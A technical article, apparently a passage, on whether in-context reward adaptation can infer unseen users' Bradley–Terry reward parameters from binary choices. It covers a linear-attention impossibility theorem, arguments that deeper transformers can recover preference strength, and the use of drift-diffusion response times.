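# Robustness of in-context reward adaptation to reward parameters unseen in training

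## What it means to infer someone's reward parameters in context

A reward model is a program that scores the possible outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answers, by how much a person would like them. Developers fit reward models to records of human choices and then train language models to produce answers that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But people want different things, so a reward model fitted to many people's choices can be wrong about any one of them. In-context reward adaptation addresses this by including a handful of one person's choices in the model's input. The model infers from them what that person values and predicts their next choice, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

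In-context reward adaptation is meant for people whose reward parameters were not seen in training, so its value depends on which of these people it works for. Some resemble the people in the training data, while others can differ from them in several mathematically distinct ways. Whether the method works for someone also depends on how success is measured, because a model can predict a person's choices correctly and still misjudge how strong the preferences behind them are.

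### Choices, features and weights

The data are comparisons in which a person sees a prompt and two candidate answers and picks one. To generalise from these picks, researchers describe each answer by a list of features, which are numbers for things like length or technical detail, and assume that the person attaches a weight to each feature. The vector of these weights is the person's reward parameter, θ, and the reward of an answer is the weighted sum of its features. A comparison depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. That difference is φᵀθ, the same weighted sum applied to the difference feature φ, which is one answer's features minus the other's.

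The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns that difference into a probability:

P(the person picks the first answer) = σ(φᵀθ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When two options have equal reward, the chance of choosing either one is 50%. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, people therefore sometimes make inconsistent choices, mostly when the rewards are close. The size of the reward difference, regardless of sign, is the preference strength. Doubling θ strengthens every preference without reversing any, so the direction of θ represents what a person prefers and its length represents how reliably their choices follow those preferences.

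Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use this set-up for the theory of in-context adaptation and call a group of people with the same reward function a human type. Each type's θ comes from a population distribution, which may be continuous. A type is an idealisation. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) also gives everyone in a cluster one preference vector, but notes in a footnote that real members have similar rather than identical preferences.

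The features in the weighted sum can be as complicated as one likes. A common practice, described in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), is to remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the rest as the feature function, and fit only a linear scoring layer on top. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the features from the choices of many raters, so that each feature acts as a criterion people use, whether or not they could put it into words. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise splits the reward into a basis that all users share and a short weight vector for each user. Sun and colleagues take the features as known, so they only need to infer θ for a new user.

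### Other ways to handle a newcomer

The simplest policy is to use one reward model for everyone. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, and alternating in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives, which is the voting rule known as Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates this result. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant,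 an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out, which does great harm to the few who need it.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when a population contains groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has a minimum error above zero, however expressive its reward function is. This minimum rises as the groups' choice probabilities diverge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested general-purpose reward models on individual users' preferences, and the best model scored below 76% accuracy in every domain.

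The usual compromise is to train a fixed set of reward models. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) clusters users and trains one model per cluster, on the grounds that one model per person is impractical and a single model for everyone works poorly. Shen and colleagues learn K reward functions and treat a new user's preferences as a weighted average of the K groups' preferences. A weighted average always falls within the range of the values being averaged, so if every group picks the first answer between 60% and 80% of the time, no weighting can represent someone who picks it 95% or 20% of the time.

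Fitting new weights for each new person avoids that limit. Barreto and colleagues freeze the shared features and fit only the person's weights, which amounts to logistic regression. In their simulations, about 30 choices were enough for good predictions. Given enough informative choices, logistic regression can reach any θ, including one unlike anyone's in training, but it requires a separate optimisation for each person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) replaces that optimisation with an encoder that reads the person's choices and produces the weights in a single pass. In-context adaptation is also quick because the mapping from choices to θ is learned in training, but this means it may be limited by the range of people in the training data.

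### Demonstrations and a query in one input

In-context learning is the ability of a model to perform a task after reading a few input–output examples in its prompt, with no update to its weights. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a regression version, in which the prompt is a matrix of inputs with their outputs, followed by one last input whose output is missing. Sun and colleagues use the same format for preferences. Each of a person's labelled choices becomes a demonstration, a column that holds the difference feature φ and a label, +1 or −1, for the answer the person picked. A final column holds the difference feature of a new pair, the query, with its label blank, and the model must predict the probability that the label is +1.

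With a language model, the columns become text. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) treat each user as a separate task. Each training step samples a user, puts several of that user's labelled preferences into a prompt as demonstrations, along with a held-out pair, and adjusts the weights to better predict the user's choice in that pair. Over many users, the model learns a procedure for inferring a user's preferences from their demonstrations. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) vary the number of demonstrations between 1 and 16 during training, then steer the trained model through demonstrations alone.

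As Singh and colleagues note, N binary choices on given pairs amount to an N-bit description of the user, so four choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of people and eight at most 256. Any other information about the user has to come from what the model learned about people in training. This helps with a typical new user but may mislead the model about an atypical one, because the training loss counts errors only on people from the training population.

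### Five kinds of unseen parameter

Suppose answers differ in two features, detail and warmth, and nobody in the training data gives warmth any weight. The training population forms two clusters, one with weights on detail between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other with weights between 1.4 and 1.6. For one query, answer A has one more unit of detail than answer B and one less unit of warmth, so φ = (1, −1).

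| Person | θ (detail, warmth) | φᵀθ | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the mild training cluster | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Centre of the strong training cluster | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 82% |
| New draw from the training population | (0.55, 0) | 0.55 | 63% |
| Point between the clusters | (1, 0) | 1 | 73% |
| Direction outside the span | (0.5, 2) | −1.5 | 18% |
| Familiar direction, greater strength | (3, 0) | 3 | 95% |
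| Reversed direction | (−1, 0) | −1 | 27% |

Most published tests on "unseen users" use new people drawn from the same population as the training users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for instance, splits 1,287 participants from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot conversations, into equal seen and unseen halves. Success on such a test is useful and not guaranteed, because under Barreto and colleagues' error bound, collecting more choices from the same raters leaves a residual error that only additional raters can remove. But it is little evidence of how well a method adapts to people from other populations.

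The person at (1, 0) falls in a gap in the training population. A model that has learned to estimate a weight from the evidence should easily reach the correct answer of 73%, while one that has learned to sort people into the two clusters will answer 62% or 82%.

Adapting to the person at (0.5, 2), who loves warmth, is harder. The span of the training parameters, meaning every vector one can build by scaling and adding them, is the line where the warmth weight is zero, so nothing in training required the model to detect a preference for warmth in the demonstrations. If it detects only this person's mild taste for detail, it will give A a probability of 62% when the true value is 18%, and so predict the wrong choice. Kwon and colleagues prove, for a simplified transformer on regression tasks, that the model generalises within the span but fails outside it.

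The remaining two people both lie on the training line, so checking only the span would not flag them. The person at (3, 0) wants what the training population wants, but twice as strongly as its strong cluster. A model whose estimates top out at 1.5 will predict 82% where the truth is 95%, though it will still pick the right answer. The person at (−1, 0) prefers less detail. Everyone in the training population likes detail to some degree, so a model could do well in training by assuming that preference and inferring only its strength, but it would then fail on someone with the opposite preference. A procedure that treats the two labels symmetrically would not have this problem, because reversing every label in the demonstrations would reverse its estimate.

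Opposite tastes are unseen only if the training data lacked users on one side. The data for Singh and colleagues' movie-review task includes both users who want positive reviews and users who want negative ones. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users like or dislike each of 13 features, which allows 8,192 possible users. A held-out user may well have exactly the opposite tastes to some rater in training and still be drawn from the same population.

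All five kinds assume that the person has a θ. In this example, someone who likes detail up to a point and then finds it tedious has no θ, because no fixed weight on detail describes their preferences. Someone who cares about a quality that the features omit has no θ either. When a model learns its features from choices, this second case can overlap with the out-of-span case, because if no rater cared about warmth, their choices could not have taught the model to measure it.

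### The right choice and the right probability

Two standard ways to score a prediction about a person are accuracy and calibration, which *RewardUQ* (2026) treats as complementary. Accuracy, or win rate, is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the answer the person picked. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with weather forecasts, where it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size.

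With linear rewards, an estimated θ ranks every possible pair correctly exactly when it points in the true direction, whatever its length. Calibration on every pair also requires the right length. Estimating (1.5, 0) for a person whose true θ is (3, 0) therefore leaves accuracy unchanged but makes calibration much worse. Misjudging the size of the weights is sure to leave accuracy unchanged only if all weights are off by the same factor. Suppose the true θ is (3, 1) and the model shrinks only the larger weight, estimating (1.5, 1). If one option offers one more unit of detail and the other offers two more units of warmth, the predicted chance that the person prefers the more detailed option falls from 73% to 38%, which flips the predicted choice.

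Whether calibration matters depends on how the inferred reward is used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a correct ordering is enough for picking the best of several candidate answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where ordering is not enough, in which a system must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. That system has to know how much the person prefers one outcome to another. It needs only the relative sizes of the reward differences, because halving θ leaves the ranking of every gamble unchanged. The overall length of θ matters when a system weighs one person's wishes against another's, or judges whether it is sure enough to act without asking.

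Accuracy and calibration can each make a model look better or worse than it is. People at the centre of the mild cluster pick A only 62% of the time, so even a model with their exact θ would be wrong on 38% of such pairs, and low accuracy may reflect a person's near-indifference. Calibration figures usually pool people, so a model that predicts 82% both for someone who picks A 95% of the time and for someone who picks it 69% of the time looks perfect on average but is wrong about each. However, Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between the two scores across RLHF reward models.

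Hong and colleagues therefore separately test whether a model's choices follow the demonstrated preference and whether they shift in proportion when the demonstrations are mixed. The distinction also matters for Sun and colleagues' results, because their impossibility theorem concerns probabilities while their experiments count correct choices. The theorem shows that a one-layer model given only binary choices must misjudge some people, even with unlimited data.

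## What binary choices allow a one-layer model to recover

Sun and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem for a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which is small enough that one can work out what it learns. Linear attention omits the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights summing to one. This model incorrectly estimates how strongly people prefer things, but the same choices contain enough information to determine θ, and deeper transformers can extract it.

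### How the layer turns choices into a prediction

An attention layer scores each demonstration against the query and adds up the demonstrations' contents, weighted by those scores. Sun and colleagues fix most of the layer's weights at 0 or 1. The contents are then the labels z (+1 or −1), and the score of a demonstration with difference feature φ is φᵀUφ_q, where φ_q is the query's difference feature and U is a matrix learned in training. Averaging over M demonstrations and applying the logistic function gives the prediction:

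P(the person picks the first answer) = σ(μ̂ᵀUφ_q), where μ̂ = (1/M) Σ zφ.

The true probability is σ(θᵀφ_q), so the model in effect estimates θ as Uᵀμ̂. The vector μ̂ summarises the demonstrations, and U acts as the decoder, a fixed map from that summary to a prediction.

As demonstrations accumulate, μ̂ settles down to its expected value. For a given φ, the average label is the chance of +1 minus the chance of −1, which is 2σ(φᵀθ) − 1. This equals tanh(φᵀθ/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The summary of a person with reward parameter θ therefore approaches

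μ(θ) = E[tanh(φᵀθ/2) φ].

Each comparison adds its difference feature to the summary, weighted by how consistently the person would choose the same option, so near-ties add almost nothing. Once the person would choose the same option almost every time, a stronger preference hardly changes the summary.

### The bias that remains with unlimited data

Theorem 1 rules out bad training as the cause of any errors, provided that the difference features and the entries of U are bounded, and that both the difference features and people's summaries vary in every direction. The training loss is then strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so standard optimisation will find the best U. If each training prompt contains N demonstrations, this U differs from Ū, the best decoder for infinitely long prompts, by an amount of order 1/N.

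For Ū to predict every query correctly for every person, Ūᵀμ(θ) would have to equal θ for every θ. But μ is nonlinear because tanh flattens out, and multiplying by a fixed matrix cannot undo that nonlinearity. Theorem 2 shows that, for some feature distributions and populations, some person's predicted choice probability stays a fixed distance from the true one even as the training prompts and that person's demonstrations both grow without limit.

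The proof uses a single feature, with φ equal to +1 or −1 equally often, so that μ(θ) = tanh(θ/2). Write m for this value, and suppose that m is spread uniformly between −1 and 1 across the population. In other words, every probability of choosing the option with more of the feature, from 0% to 100%, is equally common. The decoder is now one number, u, and setting the slope of the training loss to zero gives

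E[m tanh(um/2)] = E[m²] = 1/3.

The left side increases with u and reaches 1/3 at u ≈ 2.6. (The paper's appendix defines μ as tanh(θ/2) but later halves it, which would make u about 5.2. The proof only requires u to be below 6, so this error does not affect the theorem.) With unlimited demonstrations, the model then makes the following predictions for people of different preference strengths.

| True θ | Model's estimate of θ | True chance of picking the preferred option | Predicted chance |
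|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 62% | 65% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 73% | 77% |
| 2 | 1.98 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 2.35 | 95% | 91% |
| 6 | 2.59 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The right decoder for a person with parameter θ would be θ/tanh(θ/2), which is 2.16 at θ = 1 and 6.03 at θ = 6. Training produces a compromise between these values, so the model overestimates mild preferences and underestimates strong ones. Since m is at most 1, the estimate of θ cannot exceed 2.6, and the predicted probability cannot exceed about 93%.

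These errors are small in percentage points, at most about 4 too high and 7 too low, but larger when expressed as odds. The person at θ = 6 picks the preferred option about 400 times as often as the other, while the model predicts a ratio of 13 to 1. A system that used these predictions and acted without asking only when it was 99% sure of someone's wishes would always have to ask this person. The model still predicts the right choice for everyone in the example, because u is positive and tanh preserves sign.

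### Who is affected

Theorem 2 guarantees an error for a person who belongs to the training population. In the example, about one person in 200 has a weight of 6 or more in absolute value, so a long enough training run includes many such people. The theorem therefore concerns underfitting, because the model is too simple to represent its own training population correctly. It would hold even if no new kind of person ever appeared.

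The model can still be less accurate for types of people it did not see in training. Suppose the training population consists of only two types, θ = 1 and θ = −1. A decoder of 2.16 is exactly right for both, so the model has no bias on either. For a new person at θ = 3, it predicts 88% when the true value is 95%. A decoder trained on the broader population in the table would predict 91% for the same person, so narrowing the training population increased the bias at θ = 3 while removing it at θ = 1 and θ = −1.

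The estimate is also capped when there are several features. The summary μ(θ) cannot be longer than the average length of φ, so with bounded features any fixed matrix U limits how long the estimate can be, and the estimate will be too short for anyone whose θ exceeds that limit. When t is small, tanh(t/2) is close to t/2, so for people with mild preferences μ(θ) is close to ½Σθ, where Σ = E[φφᵀ] describes how the difference features vary. The decoder 2Σ⁻¹ is almost exact for these people. How much the bias matters therefore depends on how widely preference strength varies between people.

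### The choices still determine θ

In their introduction, Sun and colleagues claim more broadly that adapting to unseen people with binary labels alone is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". They argue that binary comparisons reveal only the sign of φᵀθ, and that μ maps the possible values of θ onto a curved, typically low-dimensional surface, where different people may become indistinguishable. They add response times to the input for this reason. In their limitations section, however, they confine the theory to linear attention.

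The broader claim is false. Take two people with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and let a = φᵀθ₁ and b = φᵀθ₂ be their reward differences on the same comparison. Then

(μ(θ₁) − μ(θ₂))ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₂) = E[(tanh(a/2) − tanh(b/2))(a − b)].

Because tanh is increasing, the two factors inside the expectation always have the same sign, so the right side is positive unless a = b on every comparison. If the difference features span the feature space, this happens only when θ₁ = θ₂, so people with different θ always have different summaries. Equivalently, μ is the gradient of the strictly convex function 2E[log cosh(φᵀθ/2)], and the gradient of a strictly convex function is one-to-one. The derivative of μ is also invertible everywhere, so the summaries fill a region with as many dimensions as θ.

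Preference strength is recoverable because Bradley–Terry choices are noisy. A single choice gives little more than a hint of direction, but if someone picks A over B 73% of the time, their rewards for A and B must differ by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If people always chose the option with the higher reward, their choices would reveal the direction of θ but not its length.

The one-layer model does not even lose any of this information when it averages. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihood of M choices is

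(M/2) μ̂ᵀθ − Σ log(2 cosh(φᵀθ/2)),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations. The labels appear only inside μ̂. Anyone who has μ̂ and the list of difference features has everything the labels can contribute to an estimate of θ. The failure lies entirely in the decoding.

Logistic regression decodes the summary correctly by choosing the θ that minimises the log-loss on a person's choices. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) describes this as the typical way to estimate a reward parameter from binary preferences. The minimising θ̂ solves (1/M) Σ tanh(φᵀθ̂/2)φ = μ̂, so logistic regression inverts the tanh curve, which the matrix U cannot do. With the single ±1 feature, the solution is θ̂ = log((1 + μ̂)/(1 − μ̂)), which tends to the true θ as choices accumulate, however large θ is.

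Very strong preferences remain hard to measure by any method with realistic amounts of data. The person at θ = 6 goes against their preference about once in 400 choices, and estimating their weight with a standard error of 1 takes roughly 400 choices. The chance that all 16 demonstrations follow the person's preference is 96% at θ = 6 and 46% at θ = 3, and when they all do, no architecture can tell the two people apart.

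### The same layer without the bias

Even the one-layer model can sometimes cope with binary labels. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, analysed the same linear-attention layer with the same kind of labels and found no lasting bias. The difference is in how they generate the data. They pick each label with a fair coin flip, then draw the features from that label's Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. The two clouds have different centres but share a covariance matrix Λ, which describes their spread.

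Under this scheme, the probability of a label is still a logistic function of θᵀx, where x is the feature vector and θ is Λ⁻¹ times the difference between the two centres. The summary is now exactly ½Λθ, which is linear in θ. As training prompts get longer, the trained decoder tends to 2Λ⁻¹, and the error in the predicted probability shrinks at the rate 1/N + 1/√M. This holds for any pair of centres at test time, including pairs that never occurred in training, provided that the covariance is the same as in training, the two labels are equally common, and the two centres are equally far from the origin when distance is measured relative to Λ.

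Preference data meet the last two conditions if the order of the two answers is random, because swapping the answers reverses both φ and the label. But the scheme also requires the comparisons to change with the person, so someone with a stronger taste for detail would have to see pairs of answers that differ more in detail. Sun and colleagues instead assume that the difference features are independent of θ, which is natural when everyone judges pairs from the same pool. The bias in Theorem 2 thus comes from combining a fixed pool of comparisons with a linear decoder.

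Depth also helped in Shen and colleagues' experiments. When the training data had unequal centre distances or several different covariances, the one-layer model deteriorated more than a three-layer transformer with softmax attention.

### Logistic regression inside a deeper transformer

A deeper transformer can decode the summary correctly by working in steps. Gradient descent on the logistic loss starts from a guess w, usually zero, and repeatedly adds a multiple of the average of

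(½(z + 1) − σ(wᵀφ)) φ

over the demonstrations. The bracket is the gap between what the person chose, coded as 1 or 0, and the probability that w assigns to it. At w = 0 that probability is always 50%, so the first step adds a multiple of μ̂ and nothing else. The one-layer model stops there, with U setting the size and direction of the step. Later steps compare the person's choices with the current guess's predictions, and keep adjusting w until the two agree on average. In the ±1 example with unlimited demonstrations, they stop only when tanh(w/2) = tanh(θ/2), which means w = θ.

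*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that a transformer can do this in context. In its construction, each attention layer approximates one step of gradient descent. The attention uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and many heads together approximate the logistic curve. With M demonstrations, standard Gaussian features and Bradley–Terry labels, about log M layers are enough, provided that M is at least a constant multiple of the number of features d. The mean squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities is of order d/M, so it vanishes as M grows.

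This guarantee covers every θ up to a maximum length fixed in advance. Raising this maximum worsens the constants in the error bound. For features that are not Gaussian, the theorem requires tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It also requires enough comparisons with moderate reward differences, and the features must vary in every direction among those comparisons. Without them, the labels are almost perfectly predictable and provide little information about preference strength.

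In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) keep linear attention and add ReLU layers between the attention layers. Their construction approximates Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient and so needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. A model with linear attention can therefore perform logistic regression if it has enough layers and some nonlinearity between them. The theorem assumes that every feature vector has length at most 1 and that the loss includes a ridge penalty, a term that grows with the length of the estimate.

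That penalty matters for people with strong preferences. Giannou and colleagues use noise-free labels, which always match the sign of φᵀθ, so the length of the estimate depends on the penalty and the sample rather than on how strong the person's preferences are. Even with noisy labels, the penalty caps the estimate's length. At 0.1, the penalty strength in their experiment, no estimate can be longer than about 3.7. Weakening the penalty raises the cap but also increases the width their construction needs.

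Ordinary softmax attention can also recover the direction of θ. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) show that a softmax layer with a single attention head can perform exactly one step of normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss. The loss is exponential, exp(−zφᵀw), rather than logistic. They trained one such layer to imitate a step of ordinary gradient descent and proved that it learns the normalised version instead. Applying the trained layer repeatedly recovers the direction, with an error that shrinks with more repetitions and more demonstrations.

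Zhang and Cao assume noise-free labels and a θ of length 1, so their guarantee does not cover preference strength. But the match between layers and steps holds for any labels, including Bradley–Terry choices. Someone who picks the first answer with probability p contributes an expected exponential loss of pe⁻ᵗ + (1 − p)eᵗ when the estimated reward difference is t. This loss is smallest at t = ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is half the true reward difference. With bounded features, a small enough step size and unlimited noisy choices, the repeated layer would therefore converge to θ/2, and doubling its output would give θ, so a standard attention mechanism can recover preference strength from binary choices.

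These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, which is enough to refute the impossibility claim, but they do not prove that training on a given population will find them. Bai and colleagues show that their constructions can be learned from a number of training sequences polynomial in the problem size, and Zhang and Cao prove that training converges for their single layer. But Zhang and Cao train on directions of θ spread evenly over all possibilities, so no direction is missing from training. Their out-of-distribution guarantee concerns new feature distributions, not new directions of θ, and it covers those that are centred on zero and log-concave, a class that includes Gaussian and Laplace distributions.

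Training on a narrow population does little to favor logistic regression. If everyone in training has θ = 1 or θ = −1, the best strategy with a few demonstrations is to infer which of the two types the person is and predict with that type's exact weight. This achieves a lower training loss than logistic regression, which has to estimate the weight. It fails, however, for a new person with θ = 3, no matter how many choices they supply. A deep transformer could learn to adapt to that person, but training on this population would reward it for identifying one of the two types instead.

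### When the predicted choice is still right

In the one-feature example, the one-layer model gets the strength of preferences wrong and every choice right. With several features, this depends on whether the decoder distorts the direction of θ as well as its length. For Gaussian features centred on zero, a formula known as Stein's identity gives the answer. It states that E[φg(φ)] = ΣE[∇g(φ)] for any smooth function g whose expectations exist. Taking g(φ) = tanh(φᵀθ/2) gives

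μ(θ) = c(θ)Σθ, where c(θ) = ½E[sech²(φᵀθ/2)],

and sech² is the slope of tanh. The factor c(θ) is a positive number below ½ that shrinks as preferences get stronger. All of the curvature in μ is in this one number, and the summary always points along Σθ.

If the learned decoder is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹, the model's estimate is a positive multiple of θ. The model then ranks every pair of answers correctly for every person, including people with reversed tastes or much stronger preferences than anyone in training. Its only errors are in how confident it is.

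Training produces such a decoder when the direction and strength of people's preferences are unrelated in the training population. Strength means √(θᵀΣθ), the typical size of a person's reward differences. The conditions for the best U then reduce to a single equation for the multiple. The population must also span the feature space, as Theorem 1 requires, because otherwise the loss with unlimited demonstrations does not fully determine U.

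When direction and strength are related, the model can choose wrongly. Suppose detail and warmth vary independently with variance 1. Half the training population cares strongly about detail alone, with θ = (4, 0) or (−4, 0). The other half cares mildly about warmth alone, with θ = (0, 0.5) or (0, −0.5). The best decoder multiplies the warmth part of the summary by about 2.1 and the detail part by about 5.5, because the summary heavily compresses strong preferences. With unlimited demonstrations, this decoder recovers θ exactly for all four types.

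A new person who cares equally and moderately about detail and warmth has θ = (1, 1). The model estimates (2.0, 0.8), because it treats any sign of interest in detail as a heavily compressed strong preference. Offered one more unit of detail for two fewer units of warmth, this person accepts 27% of the time, but the model predicts 61%. This person is well within the span of the training parameters and has weaker preferences than half of the training population. The error remains even with unlimited demonstrations, whereas logistic regression on the same choices would recover (1, 1).

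Non-Gaussian features can tilt the estimate even when direction and strength are unrelated. If two features are independent and each equals +1 or −1, Σ is the identity matrix, so Σθ for a person with θ = (3, 1) points along (3, 1), but their summary points along (8.5, 1). In a training population that treats the two features symmetrically, the decoder is a multiple of the identity and cannot correct this, so the model overweights the first feature relative to the second almost threefold. The model still predicts the right choice on comparisons like those in training, where both features differ by the same amount, but it predicts the wrong one when an option in a new pair offers one more unit of the first feature and five fewer of the second.

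Label noise is less of a threat to the predicted choice. *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2024) studies linear transformers trained on random linear classification tasks. It proves that, in some settings, such a model can reproduce every label in its prompt, including those flipped at random, and still classify new examples almost optimally.

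Because shrinking θ never changes the predicted choice, any extra errors on unfamiliar types in Sun and colleagues' simulation must have another cause.

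## How response times restore the guarantee

The one-layer model is biased because a person's average choice levels off as their preferences get stronger. Sun and colleagues correct this by including each choice's response time in the demonstrations. Response times keep falling as preferences strengthen, even when the choices are almost perfectly consistent. Under a standard psychological model, choices and response times can be combined into a summary that is linear in θ, which one layer of linear attention can decode. However, their method needs many people with the same θ to answer the same questions, which a single new user cannot provide. Other estimators need only one timed answer per question.

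### Choice as accumulating evidence

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts steadily towards the better option, at a speed equal to the reward difference φᵀθ, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks the first answer if the total reaches an upper boundary and the second if it reaches a lower one. Sun and colleagues place the boundaries at +½ and −½, so the total after time τ is

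S(τ) = φᵀθ·τ + B(τ),

where B is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous noise. A strong preference carries the total quickly to the correct boundary. When the options are nearly tied, the noise decides, and it takes longer. The chance of reaching the upper boundary first is σ(φᵀθ), so anyone who ignores the times is left with the Bradley–Terry model.

At the moment of choice, t, the total equals z/2, where z is +1 or −1. The noise averages to zero, so the average total equals the drift multiplied by the average time. This gives E[z]/2 = φᵀθ·E[t], or

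φᵀθ = E[z] / (2E[t]).

For example, someone with a reward difference of 1 picks the first answer 73.1% of the time and the second 26.9%, so E[z] is 0.462. The model's formula for the average time, tanh(φᵀθ/2)/(2φᵀθ), gives 0.231, and 0.462/(2 × 0.231) recovers the reward difference of 1. Time is in the model's units, in which a tie takes 0.25 on average. If a person takes an average of five seconds over a tie, 0.231 corresponds to 4.6 seconds.

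| Reward difference | Chance of picking the better option | Average response time | Choices needed | Timed choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.151 | 22 | 7 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.083 | 405 | 12 |

The last two columns, derived from the likelihood of the data under the model, give the approximate number of answers needed to estimate the reward difference with a standard error of 1. Between reward differences of 3 and 6, the choices barely change but the average time falls by 45%. This is why 12 timed choices can give as precise an estimate as about 400 untimed ones when a preference is very strong. For weak preferences, timing adds almost no precision.

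In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to interactive preference learning, where a system chooses its questions as it goes. They give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. Although every skip records the same choice, a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. Using response times consistently helped their algorithm find a participant's favourite option. Because the answers were simulated, this tests the estimator but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

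### A summary that is linear in θ

Sun and colleagues keep the one-layer model but replace the label z in its summary with the ratio z/t. For each question, z and t are now averages over K people of the same type. With N demonstrations, the summary is

ŝ = (1/N) Σ (z/t) φ.

As K grows, z/t approaches 2φᵀθ. As N grows too, ŝ approaches E[2φφᵀθ] = 2Σθ, where Σ = E[φφᵀ] as before. The tanh no longer appears, so a fixed matrix can now recover θ.

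Training asks the model to predict the ratio z/t for the query, and penalises the squared error. With unlimited data, the loss is

2E[(θᵀ(ΣU − I)φ_q)²],

where I is the identity matrix. Setting U = Σ⁻¹ makes the error zero for every θ at once. The mix of types in training only determines how heavily each type's errors count, which stops mattering when there are no errors. With binary labels, by contrast, the best U was a compromise between types that needed different decoders.

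In the earlier example, the model trained on choices estimated (2.0, 0.8) for a new person who cared equally about detail and warmth, at (1, 1). With response times, the decoder is the identity matrix, and the model recovers (1, 1) exactly. Its output is twice the reward difference, so halving it and applying the logistic function gives a probability. For the trade of two units of warmth for one of detail, this gives the correct 27% instead of 61%.

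Theorem 3 in Sun and colleagues' paper establishes that Σ⁻¹ is the only minimiser of the loss with unlimited data, and that the decoder learned from finite data differs from it by at most order 1/√N + 1/√K. Corollary 1 then bounds the expected squared error of the model's output for a new type with any θ. The bound is of order

1/M + 1/N + 1/K + 1/√(NK).

Here N is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt, M is the number of demonstrations from the new type, and K is the number of people whose answers are averaged for each question, in training and afterwards. The last term never exceeds the average of 1/N and 1/K, so it does not change the rate. The bound goes to zero only if all three numbers grow, so a larger M cannot make up for a small K.

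The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the training types span the feature space. With this last assumption, the corollary covers people who fall in a gap between training types, have stronger preferences than anyone in training, or want the opposite. But the same assumption excludes the hardest case, people whose preferences lie outside the span of the training types, because that span is the whole space.

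The condition fails if nobody in training cares about warmth. Suppose detail and warmth vary independently and symmetrically around zero. Response times make the summary linear, but its warmth part contains only noise during training, so the best decoder ignores it. The model therefore still leaves out warmth, which matters most to the person at (0.5, 2), and still predicts the wrong choice.

### Why K people must answer the same question

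The identity uses the ratio of two averages, E[z]/E[t]. A single answer gives only z/t, and averaging z/t over many answers gives a different number. Under the drift-diffusion model, z and t are independent for a given reward difference, so the average of z/t is E[z]·E[1/t]. E[1/t] is larger than 1/E[t] because very short response times have very large reciprocals.

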